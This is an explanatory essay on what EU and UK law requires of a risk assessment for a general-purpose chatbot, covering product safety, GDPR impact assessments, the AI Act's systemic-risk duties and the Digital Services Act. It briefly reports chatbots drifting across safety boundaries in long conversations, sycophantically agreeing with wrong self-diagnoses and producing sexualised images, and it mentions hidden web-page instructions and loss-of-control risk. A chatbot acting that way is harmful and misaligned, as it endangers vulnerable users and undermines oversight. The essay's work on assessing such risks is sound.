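# What a legally adequate risk assessment of a general-purpose chatbot would contain

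## What the law means by a risk assessment, and why a chatbot is hard to assess

A risk assessment is a structured account, usually written, of how a product or activity could hurt people, how likely and how serious the harm would be, and whether the remaining danger is acceptable. Makers of machinery, toys and chemicals have produced them for decades. Several EU and UK laws can now require one from the provider of a general-purpose chatbot, a conversational service such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok that runs on a language model and that people can use for almost anything. The provider is the company that puts the service, or the model inside it, on the market.

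Much of the vocabulary in these laws comes from the safety of physical products, and it is easiest to learn there.

### The vocabulary of risk

In July 2026 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced a recall of about 11,480 toaster ovens. According to CPSC's *Panasonic Recalls Electric Toaster Ovens Due to Shock and Fire Hazards* (2026), a fibreglass sleeve did not always cover the power cord properly, which could leave the cord with too little insulation. The manufacturer knew of four reports of tripped circuit breakers or outlets and one of an oven that had stopped working, but nobody had reported a fire or an injury.

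The poorly insulated cord is a hazard, which *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, defines as a potential source of harm. The harm is the electric shock or kitchen fire it could cause. Risk combines the severity of that harm with its likelihood. *Article 3* of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, defines risk in almost the same words.

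The European Commission's *Risk Assessment Guidelines for Consumer Products* (2018), written for national authorities, use a ladder to distinguish hazard from risk, which people often confuse. Falling is a hazard that no ladder design can remove, but most people who climb a ladder come down unhurt. The guidelines then set out three steps. First, the assessor imagines an injury scenario, stage by stage, and grades the injury on a four-level scale, from harm that normally heals completely to serious permanent disability or death. Second, the assessor estimates the probability of that scenario. Third, the assessor uses a table to combine severity and probability into a risk level of low, medium, high or serious.

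Suppose, using invented figures, that one oven in 100 has a short sleeve, that the cord wears through in one of every 50 such ovens, and that somebody touches the bare wire in one of every ten of those cases. The likelihood of a shock is then 1/100 × 1/50 × 1/10, or one in 50,000 for each oven sold.

A safeguard is anything that removes the hazard or lowers the risk. ISO/IEC rank safeguards by preference: first a safer design (a sleeve that always fits), then a guard or protective device (a cut-out that stops the current), and last a warning in the manual. The ranking reflects experience that guards can fail and users may not follow instructions. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. If better manufacturing cut the share of short sleeves from one in 100 to one in 10,000, the residual risk of a shock would be one in five million.

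Risk is never zero, so ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and they tie what is tolerable to the current values of society. The last step of a risk assessment is to judge what risk people should have to tolerate, and measurement alone cannot settle that.

The definition of harm matters more for a chatbot than for an oven, because the narrowest definition leaves out much of what a chatbot can do to people. ISO/IEC limit harm to injury or damage to health, property and the environment. The *Risk Lexicon* (2021) from the UK's product safety regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), also includes mental, social and economic effects. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights, as well as death and serious damage to health.

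### What makes a chatbot different

ISO/IEC's procedure begins with the likely users, the intended use and the reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning misuse that results from readily predictable human behaviour. The Panasonic oven has six cooking menus, so its list of intended uses is short. A general-purpose chatbot has no such list. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes people using ChatGPT for search, coding, writing, life advice, coaching and emotional support. The harm also depends on the user, since a plan for a three-day fast may have no effect on one person but put someone with an eating disorder in hospital.

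The same question can also bring a sound answer today and a bad one tomorrow, because a language model builds its reply piece by piece and usually picks each piece partly at random. If a dangerous answer turns up once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who asks the question 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. The user's earlier messages affect the answer too. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) reports that when a user keeps raising alternative concerns, a model becomes less confident in its first answer and gets worse at recognising a correct explanation when the user offers one. In a conversation about symptoms, the model could end up agreeing with a wrong self-diagnosis.

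Long conversations also make a chatbot hard to assess. The UK government points out in *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026) that a chatbot deals with one person in private, often for hours, which makes harm hard for parents to see and for regulators to find. OpenAI conceded in August 2025 that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. Its example was a chatbot that correctly gives a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but, many messages later, offers an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

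*The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many turns it took chatbots to cross a boundary, for instance by promising a patient that they would definitely be fine or by taking on the role of a doctor. GPT-5.2, a language model, wrote 50 profiles of imaginary patients and played each of them in conversations of up to 20 turns with three chatbots. A conversation ended if the chatbot crossed a boundary. The first breach came on average at turn 9.21 when the patient followed a fixed path of rising pressure, and at turn 4.64 when the patient adapted to each reply. A test made of single messages would have stopped well before either point. The figures are weak evidence of how often such failures happen to real users, because the simulated patients had instructions to push, GPT-5.2 also judged the replies, and the three chatbots ran on models that are no longer current.

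OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long test conversations improved by 50% when the subject was suicide and self-harm, and by 16% when it was harming others. It also describes how warning signs can be spread over several separate chats, each harmless by itself. An assessor needs to know how often the chatbot still fails, which can't be determined from a percentage improvement over an earlier version alone.

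That earlier version may not last long in any case. GPT-5 was ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, and by May 2026 the default was GPT-5.5 Instant. The Panasonic oven, by contrast, was on sale as a single model for about a year and a half. The European Commission already warns assessors in its product guidelines to treat accident statistics with care, because the product may have changed since they were collected. This problem arises occasionally with a kettle or a ladder but routinely with a chatbot, so evidence about last year's chatbot model is only indirect evidence about this year's.

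### Model and service

One model can run behind many services, and different laws apply to the model and to the services. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that existing definitions are often ambiguous about where a model ends and a system begins. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers set by training) and its architecture, while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

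For a chatbot, the model is the set of numbers produced by training, and the service is what people use, which includes the model, the screen they type into, the memory of earlier chats, web search, filters and age rules. The AI Act's nearest term for the service is "AI system". *Recital 97*, one of the Act's explanatory notes (in the Future of Life Institute's edition), says that a model becomes a system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added. It also says that when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system on the market, the duties for models apply in addition to those for systems. A company that trains a model and runs a chatbot on it therefore has both the model and the service to assess.

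Sun and colleagues describe two cases that depended on the boundary between a model and the application built around it. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. It blamed the application rather than the underlying model, because components around the model had led it to produce the material. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its model. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures for users, but the data may still have been embedded in the model, where changes to the service could not remove it.

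An assessor has to consider both the model and the system built around it. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, the EU's voluntary code of July 2025 for general-purpose AI, covers models and not systems. But its signatories accept that an assessment should include the software around the model as far as they can reasonably foresee it (*Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute). Testing only the model leaves out the filters that protect users, and testing only one service doesn't show what the same model might do in another service that has no filters.

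Online safety law draws even finer distinctions, based on what a chatbot can do. *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), from Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, explains that a chatbot falls outside the Online Safety Act if its users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. As a result, when Ofcom opened an investigation in 2026 into the social network X over sexualised images that Grok had created, it could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. On 8 December, the government opened a consultation on closing that gap.

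The EU has a similar problem. The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT counts as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), but much of what people do with ChatGPT involves no search. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess, but they consider the question open.

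### Four bodies of law

Product safety law protects consumers' health and physical safety. Data protection law, chiefly the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart, protects people's rights over their personal data, which can include what they confide in a chatbot. The AI Act's rules on the most capable general-purpose models protect the public against large-scale harm from those models. Online safety law (the UK's Online Safety Act and the EU's Digital Services Act) protects users against illegal or harmful content.

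Questions of health, content and personal data overlap. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to stop eating, and the provider keeps the conversation to train its next model, that conversation raises all three.

### What "adequate" can mean

Somebody who calls a risk assessment adequate may be making any of four claims:

- The provider made an assessment.
- The process was sound: the provider looked for the relevant hazards, gathered suitable evidence and reasoned from it properly.
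- The conclusions were right: the risks really were about as large as the assessment put them, and really were acceptable.
- The product turned out safe.

The number of reported injuries can be a poor guide to whether a risk assessment was correct. Nobody had reported an injury from the recalled ovens, yet an assessment that called the cord acceptable would have been wrong. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the absence of accidents is no reason to presume that the risk is low. Injuries can also occur when the assessment was correct. Suppose an assessment correctly puts the yearly chance of some serious harm at one in a million for each user, and everyone agrees that this is tolerable. A service with ten million users would then have about ten such injuries a year on average, none of which would show that the assessment was mistaken.

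Most of the duties on chatbot providers require a sound process. The Online Safety Act, for example, requires a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk of illegal content, a phrase quoted in the law firm Katten's *Ofcom’s Investigations into AI Platforms*. The Code of Practice likewise sets out a sequence: identify the risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable, and if they are not, add safeguards and start again.

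Whether the law should also test the conclusions is in dispute. The argument for doing so is that the provider chooses the scenarios, the figures and the cut-off for what is acceptable, and has a financial interest in the result. If its estimate is bad, careful documentation doesn't protect anyone. The Digital Services Act already goes a little way towards testing conclusions, since Vermeulen and Lemoine note that approved outside researchers can request data to judge whether a service's safeguards are adequate.

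The argument against letting a regulator overrule a provider's risk estimate is that there may be no agreed right answer to test it against, so the regulator might only be replacing one guess with another. The Commission accepts in its guidelines that, even for ordinary consumer goods, different assessors may reach different conclusions because they have different data or experience. For advanced AI, the assessment methods themselves are unsettled, and signatories to the Code of Practice acknowledge that finding the most effective ones "remains an evolving challenge".

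Whether the law tests an assessment's process or its conclusions matters less when the assessment is very poor. If a provider tests only single messages and concludes that long conversations carry little risk, an authority can reject the assessment for its reasoning without having to state the true risk. The case is harder when a competent provider tests long conversations properly but estimates the chance of serious harm at one in a million and is wrong by a factor of ten. That assessment stands if the law tests the process but fails if it tests the conclusions, even though the provider may have had no way of knowing its estimate was wrong.

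## Duties that attach to the product and to personal data

EU product safety law sets requirements for both the process of a risk assessment and its result. The main text is the General Product Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Article 9 requires manufacturers to analyse a consumer product's risks before they put it on the market, and Article 5 allows them to market only safe products. A manufacturer that analyses the risks carefully but wrongly concludes that the product is safe can still breach Article 5. Data protection law mainly requires a sound process, but it covers a wider range of harms.

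### The manufacturer's risk analysis

The manufacturer is whoever makes a product, or has it made, and markets it under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) give the example of a company that buys mugs from another firm, puts its logo on them and so becomes their manufacturer. By the same reasoning, a company that runs a chatbot under its own brand on somebody else's model would count as the chatbot's manufacturer and would have to analyse the risks itself.

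Article 9 requires the manufacturer to carry out an internal risk analysis before launch and prepare technical documentation describing the product and the characteristics that matter for its safety. If the possible risks warrant it, the documentation must also contain the analysis of those risks, the measures that remove or reduce them, any test results and a list of the standards the manufacturer applied. The manufacturer must keep the file up to date, retain it for ten years after the product goes on the market and show it to the authorities on request. The Commission wants the file to include every risk the manufacturer has identified, however small. Its optional template has a separate entry for each risk, with a description and the measures taken against it.

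The Commission expects one file for each product model, and separate files for units whose different features may affect safety. A chatbot has no units in that sense, but a version that remembers past chats may pose different risks from one that does not, so the cautious course is to document them separately. Replacing the language model would at least require updating the file, even if the interface stayed the same, because the Commission says the file should reflect changes in a product's composition.

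A product is safe if, under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use, it presents no risk or only the minimum risks compatible with its use. Those minimum risks must be acceptable and consistent with a high level of protection for consumers' health and safety. The conditions of use include how long people actually use the product. If some users can be expected to talk to a chatbot for hours, a risk assessment that covers only short exchanges is incomplete.

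Article 6 lists what the analysis has to consider. Some of the items are familiar from physical goods, such as design, warnings and age labelling. Others bear more directly on chatbots:

- The risk to vulnerable consumers, such as children, older people and people with disabilities. An average across all users could hide a danger that mainly affects 13-year-olds.
- The product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities", where its nature makes them relevant. A trained model usually stays fixed while people use it, but a memory feature makes the service behave differently for each person over time. A test on a new account with an empty memory covers only the first day.
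- The effect of other items that determine, change or complete the way the product works. For a chatbot, these could include web search and connected apps.
- Protection against outside interference that could affect safety. An attacker might, for example, hide instructions in a web page that the chatbot reads.

Under Article 6(2), a product does not count as dangerous just because a less risky one exists. An authority therefore cannot rely only on evidence that a competitor's chatbot gives fewer harmful answers, although Article 8 lets it consider the state of the art and what consumers can reasonably expect.

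The Commission counts mental health as part of health. It advises manufacturers that a product's design and foreseen use should not cause depression, anxiety or poor sleep, or put people's cognitive abilities at risk. Emotional dependence on a chatbot would be relevant to product safety law if it made somebody ill. A leaked conversation or a discriminatory answer would usually fall outside that law unless it damaged somebody's health.

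After launch, the manufacturer must investigate complaints, keep a register of them and report accidents to the authorities. The Commission's guidelines describe a reportable accident as an occurrence "associated with the use of a product" that led to death or serious effects on health, including chronic illness. Elsewhere they refer to accidents "caused by" the product. The difference matters if a user dies by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, because the association would be clear long before anyone could establish the cause.

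### Whether a chatbot in a browser is a product

These duties apply only if the chatbot is a product. The Regulation defines a product as "any item" supplied to consumers, whether or not it connects to other items, free or for payment, including as part of a service. The definition does not mention software, although the new Product Liability Directive, which deals with compensation, does. In its guidelines, the Commission interprets "any item" to include intangible things such as apps and software, and gives chatbots as an example.

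The contrary reading relies on another line in the same guidelines, under which the Regulation does not cover services. On this reading, a chatbot used in a browser is a service, like a nurse's telephone helpline, because the program runs on the provider's computers and the user receives only text, not a copy of the software. Other parts of the Regulation are written for separate physical objects. For instance, a product must carry a type, batch or serial number, and a recall means getting the product back from consumers. The guidelines cannot settle the question, because they have no legal force and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a binding interpretation.

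Treating the chatbot as a product still seems the better reading. The Commission accepts that the Regulation covers products that consumers use within a service, such as the machines in a fitness centre, which customers operate but never take home. Somebody using a chatbot that runs on the provider's computers is in a similar position, although a treadmill is clearly separate from the gym's service and a chatbot's software is not. Under the contrary reading, the law would oddly cover a chatbot's phone app, because it is software that consumers download, but not the browser version, even though both run on the same model and carry the same risks. The assessment of the app would also have to deal with the model, because Article 6 includes outside items that determine how a product works.

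A provider could also rely on the AI Act to argue that it has no Article 9 duties. Article 2 of the European Union's product safety regulation exempts products from those duties if they are subject to specific requirements under the EU's harmonised product laws. The AI Act is one of those laws, and it requires providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. If that counts as a specific requirement, Article 9 may not apply to chatbots. The European Commission says that the regulation covers the safety risks of low-risk AI products, but does not say which of the regulation's duties apply to them.

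The argument would gain the provider little, however, because Article 5 would still apply to every risk that the AI Act leaves uncovered, and the Commission says that meeting Article 5 requires a risk assessment. A provider with EU users would therefore be wise to write the file, even though some of the work would prove unnecessary if the Court later decided that chatbots are services. If the Court decided that they are products, a provider without a file would have been in breach since launch.

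### The gap in UK product law

UK law is clearer and takes the opposite position. The *Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025* lets ministers make safety regulations for products. The Bill behind it, UK Parliament's *Product Regulation and Metrology Bill [HL]*, defined a product as "a tangible item that results from a method of production". Section 2 of the Act lets ministers set requirements for a product's intangible components, including software. They could therefore use the Act to regulate a chatbot inside a talking teddy bear, but not the same chatbot in a browser. Northern Ireland is different because the EU Regulation applies there under the Windsor Framework, a post-Brexit agreement between the UK and the EU.

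Some members of the House of Lords tried to close the gap. Baroness Crawley, the Earl of Lindsay and Lord Foster of Bath proposed an amendment to bring all digital products into scope by adding intangible items, in words close to the EU's. A later print of the Bill still covered only tangible items. Lord Holmes of Richmond, who complained in Hansard's *Product Regulation and Metrology Bill [HL] Debate* (2025) that the Bill was "completely absent of AI", proposed that "production" should include production that relies on software or AI. That would not have brought a browser chatbot into scope, because the result of the production still had to be tangible. Holmes withdrew the proposal after the minister offered a meeting (*Amendment 10*).

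Calls for product-style checks returned in November 2026, when 52 MPs and peers signed a letter asking the Business Secretary to stop the sale of AI chatbot toys to children until the toys are proven safe (Mortimer, 2026, *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves*). A campaign group had tested a plush bunny sold for children aged three and up and found that it gave sexual answers to innocent questions. Because a toy is a tangible item, the signatories could ask ministers to use existing powers.

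Two days before campaigners delivered the letter, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a broader report on the most capable AI models. It lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. The missing elements include a definition of acceptable risk, independent checks on companies' safety claims and evidence of safety before release. The report suggests that the UK may need a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, but neither it nor the letter changes the law.

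### What a product standard adds

The EU Regulation lists what a risk analysis must consider but gives little detail on how to carry one out. Product standards provide that detail, and one of the most developed is ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. Most providers of general-purpose chatbots do not have to follow it, because such a chatbot is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. They can still use its method, and Article 8 of the Regulation lists international standards among the things an assessor should take into account.

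Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer starts with a plan that sets out how much risk it will accept. Setting this limit first makes it harder to change after the results are known. The manufacturer then lists the hazards and, for each one, the hazardous situations, meaning the circumstances that expose somebody to it. An assessor can then calculate the likelihood of harm as P1 × P2, where P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation arises and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm.

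The example service is a hypothetical chatbot with 60 million monthly users in the EU and 10 million weekly users in the UK, open to anyone aged 13 or over. One hazard is advice to eat very little, and one hazardous situation is that a user with an eating disorder receives a plan for a long fast. If, using invented figures, this happens to one EU user in 100,000 each month (P1) and one in 50 of them needs hospital treatment as a result (P2), about 600 people a month would receive such a plan and 12 would go to hospital. Tests of the chatbot can help to estimate P1, but P2 depends on what people do with the plan and how ill they already are, so the provider needs medical evidence to estimate it.

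The manufacturer then chooses controls in the order of preference that ISO/IEC use for products generally, and has to verify that each control is in place and works. If a filter stopped 90% of the fasting plans, and the plans that got through were no more dangerous than those it stopped, the residual risk would be about 60 plans and 1.2 hospital admissions a month.

The manufacturer must also check whether a control creates new hazards. For example, a filter that blocks every conversation about fasting might turn away somebody asking how to get treatment. If the residual risk is still above the limit and no further control is practicable, the manufacturer may weigh it against the benefits of the intended use. The manufacturer must also judge all the residual risks together, because many small risks can add up to a large one. It must keep collecting information once the product is in use.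 A reader must be able to trace each hazard through the file, from the first analysis to the residual risk.

ISO 14971 does not set an acceptable level of risk, so a provider could follow every step and still choose a limit that a regulator considers too high. The method also works better for an insulin pump, which has one narrow use, than for a general-purpose chatbot, whose list of hazards will always be less complete.

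### When data protection law requires an assessment

Data protection law applies to a chatbot whether or not it is a product. The GDPR and the UK GDPR place the duty to assess on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Article 35(1) requires the controller to complete a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before the processing starts if the processing is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, particularly when it uses new technologies.

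Article 35(3) names three cases that always require one:

- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people, where it leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects;
- large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or sex life, or of data about criminal convictions;
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of places open to the public.

A general-purpose chatbot with many users will almost always process sensitive data on a large scale, because people mention their health without being asked. If one in 100 of the example service's weekly UK users did so, the provider would process health data about 100,000 people a week. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court of Justice of the EU held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies even if a company does not aim to obtain it.

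The general test in Article 35(1) also suggests that a data protection impact assessment is required. In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities listed nine signs of high risk and said that two are enough to require an assessment in most cases. The example service shows at least four: highly personal data, large scale, vulnerable people (children) and new technology. A chatbot that runs entirely on the user's device and sends nothing back might be an exception, since the provider would have no conversations to process.

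### What the DPIA must contain

Article 35(7) sets out the minimum contents, which for the example service could look like this:

- **(a) A systematic description of the processing and its purposes.** The provider would follow a message from the user's phone to the model, the filters, the memory, any human reviewers and any data used for training.
- **(b) An assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes.** The service needs a user's question in order to answer it. Keeping the conversation for years to train a new model needs a separate justification.
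- **(c) An assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms.** The provider would look separately at users aged 13 to 17, who may confide in a chatbot without understanding what happens to their words.
- **(d) The measures that address those risks.** These include safeguards, security and ways of demonstrating compliance, such as shorter retention periods or a memory that does not store health details.

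The UK Information Commissioner's Office worked through these four items when it accepted Snap's revised DPIA for the My AI chatbot, but its *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) makes no finding on whether Snap's wider processing was lawful.

The phrase "rights and freedoms" makes a DPIA broader than a privacy check. Recital 75, one of the GDPR's explanatory notes, mentions physical, material and non-material damage, including discrimination, fraud and financial loss. The 2017 guidelines add freedom of speech, thought and religion. If the example service uses its memory of a user's eating disorder to write a more persuasive fasting plan, that use of personal data contributes to a physical injury, and the DPIA should cover it.

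It is less clear whether a DPIA should cover every harmful answer, such as telling a user that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. On a narrow view, the harm comes from a mistake about mushrooms and has nothing to do with personal data. On a wide view, the poisoning is a risk of the processing, because the chatbot processed the user's message to produce the reply. The wide view would turn the DPIA into a general safety assessment and require data protection authorities to judge questions of toxicology. The narrow view fits Article 35(1) better, since that article requires an assessment of the impact on "the protection of personal data". A practical test is whether the harm would have been less likely, or less serious, if the service had had less information about the user. Under this test, the DPIA should cover the fasting plan but not the mushroom answer.

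### Consultation and review

Where appropriate, the controller must seek the views of the people whose data it will process, or of their representatives. The GDPR does not specify how to consult them or how many people to ask, and it allows the controller to protect commercial interests and security. The provider of the example service could ask teenagers, parents and an eating disorder charity. If it decides not to consult, it should record why, according to the 2017 guidelines.

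The controller must also review the DPIA where necessary, and at least when the risk changes. A new memory feature or a lower minimum age would call for a review. A new default model might too, if it handles sensitive conversations differently.

Article 36 requires the controller to consult the regulator before processing starts if the DPIA shows a high risk "in the absence of measures" to reduce it. Under the 2017 guidelines, the controller must consult only if the risk is still high after its safeguards. Read literally, the article would require consultation for almost every DPIA, since a high risk is the reason for writing one. If the regulator thinks the processing would break the law, it must give written advice within eight weeks. It can extend that deadline by six weeks, and it can also prohibit the processing.

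The provider has a reason to rate its residual risk as medium, because a high rating brings delay and scrutiny. Breaches of Articles 35 and 36 can lead to fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. However, the GDPR does not require controllers to publish their DPIAs, so a regulator may never see one that wrongly reports a medium risk unless the regulator asks for it.

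### Reform in the EU and the UK

Article 35 of the GDPR requires each national authority to publish its own list of processing that needs a DPIA. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing these with EU-wide lists, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, would also draft a common template and method. Until such changes take effect, a provider has to check the national lists.

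The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 left the UK's DPIA duty in place. An earlier bill would have replaced the DPIA with a lighter assessment, but it lapsed before the 2024 general election. The 2025 Act also requires online services that children are likely to use to consider, when they design their processing, how best to protect and support children. The example service is open to users from age 13, so its provider's DPIA would need to cover this too.

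## Duties that attach to the model and to the online service

A product safety file mainly concerns individual consumers who might get hurt, and a DPIA mainly concerns individuals whose data the provider holds. The AI Act's rules for the most capable models and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) also cover harm to society as a whole, such as election interference. Both require an assessment only above a size threshold. The UK's Online Safety Act applies to small services too, but covers a narrower range of harms.

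### Which models the AI Act covers

The AI Act's duty to assess large-scale risks falls on the provider of a general-purpose model "with systemic risk". In the Act, a systemic risk is one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models that could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society on a large scale. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to carry such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers.

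A common approximation for training compute is six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of a word in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold. A model with half as many parameters, trained on the same data, would need 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and fall below it. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can then try to show that the model, exceptionally, carries no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk.

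Training compute is easy to measure, but it is only a rough guide to danger. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they cite estimates that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold within a few years, and urge the Commission to raise it or add tests based on capability.

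A company that runs a chatbot on somebody else's model usually has no duty under these rules, because they apply to the model's provider. It could take on the duty by retraining the model heavily. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a company becomes the provider of a new model if its changes take more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

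Article 55(1) gives the provider of such a model four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
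- protect the model and the computers that hold it against cyberattack.

The article sets no method for the assessment, so most large providers use the one in the Code of Practice. A provider that has not signed the Code has to show that its own method is adequate. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), such a provider can also expect more requests for information than a signatory. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, but Meta has not.

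The Code's cycle begins with identifying the risks. Every signatory must consider four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, where the model helps somebody to carry out an attack or cause an accident;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- cyber offence, where the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale;
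- harmful manipulation, where the model helps somebody to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

The signatory must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code's examples include risks to public mental health. It then analyses each risk, using model evaluations and other evidence to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Third, it compares the results with limits it set in advance and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, and repeats the process from the beginning.

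A signatory must complete the full assessment cycle before it puts the model on the market, and repeat it if later events undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at points it has chosen beforehand, for example each time training reaches a certain amount of compute. It must also keep a written framework that describes the whole process and estimates when its models will reach the next level of danger. It must confirm that framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release.

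It is doubtful whether this cycle would cover the fasting plan from the example service. A much weaker model could write the same plan, so the risk does not seem specific to the most advanced models, however many people it affects. The answer could be different if the danger came from months of skilful, personalised persuasion, because a more capable model might be much better at that. A careful assessor would ask whether the harm grows with the model's capability and, if it does not, record the reasons for leaving it out.

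### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, and require a provider to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor. Providers of models released before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

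According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff and a provider discuss how the provider can better assess and reduce risk. The Office will use its formal powers where these dialogues are not sufficient.

The AI Office nevertheless began using its formal powers within a month. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November, the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessments after recent safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

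Uuk also describes an open letter in which three research and advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers call for tougher enforcement. They point out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims such as evaluation results. Dialogue may well improve a weak assessment faster than a fine would, but the AI Office can identify a weak assessment only if its staff can check the evidence. Christoph notes that the responsible unit is small and that few independent evaluators are qualified to test these models.

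### When the high-risk rules apply instead

The AI Act has a separate set of duties for high-risk systems. Whether they apply depends mainly on what a system is for, not on how capable its model is. An open-ended chatbot usually falls outside them, but it would be covered if its provider offered it for a use listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, marking exams or assessing creditworthiness. The duties also cover AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as some medical devices. A business that puts a general-purpose chatbot to a listed use can itself become the provider of a high-risk system.

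The provider of a high-risk system must run a continuous process for managing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This duty, postponed in 2026, begins on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. From 2 December 2027, some organisations that use high-risk systems, including public bodies, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights.

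### The Digital Services Act

The DSA (Regulation (EU) 2022/2065) applies to services, not models. Article 34 covers online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as very large. Their providers must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks that come from the design, functioning or use of the service.

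"Diligently" describes how the provider must work and does not require its conclusions to be right. A provider would have a good defence if it investigated thoroughly and missed a risk nobody could have foreseen, but not if it overlooked a danger evident from complaints it had received. Article 35 is closer to a test of results, since it requires the provider to put in place safeguards that are reasonable, proportionate and effective.

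The assessment must cover four groups of risks:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including privacy, freedom of expression, non-discrimination and the rights of the child;
- negative effects on public debate, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious consequences for people's physical and mental well-being.

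The fasting plan falls within the last group, so the DSA would require the provider to consider it, even though the advice may be legal and a much weaker model could have given it. Article 55 of the AI Act may not cover this harm.

The provider must finish its first assessment by the date its duties begin and repeat it at least once a year. It must also do one before introducing any function likely to have a critical impact on the risks. The Act does not define "critical impact", but in the example service, memory that lasts for months would probably qualify, and so would a mode in which the chatbot plays a friend.

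A new language model is a harder case because users may see no new function even though every answer changes. The law firm Slaughter and May expects assessments to be more dynamic for generative AI than for traditional platforms and notes that providers have little guidance. The safer course is to treat a major model change as a new function, because the risk depends on what the chatbot tells people, and a new model can change that more than a new button can.

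The provider must pay for an independent audit of its compliance at least once a year. It then publishes the results of its risk assessment with the audit report, although it may remove confidential information. The first designated services had to comply from August 2023, but Knight Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) records that nineteen of them published their first reports in late 2024. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, and the Commission has fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million over a poor assessment.

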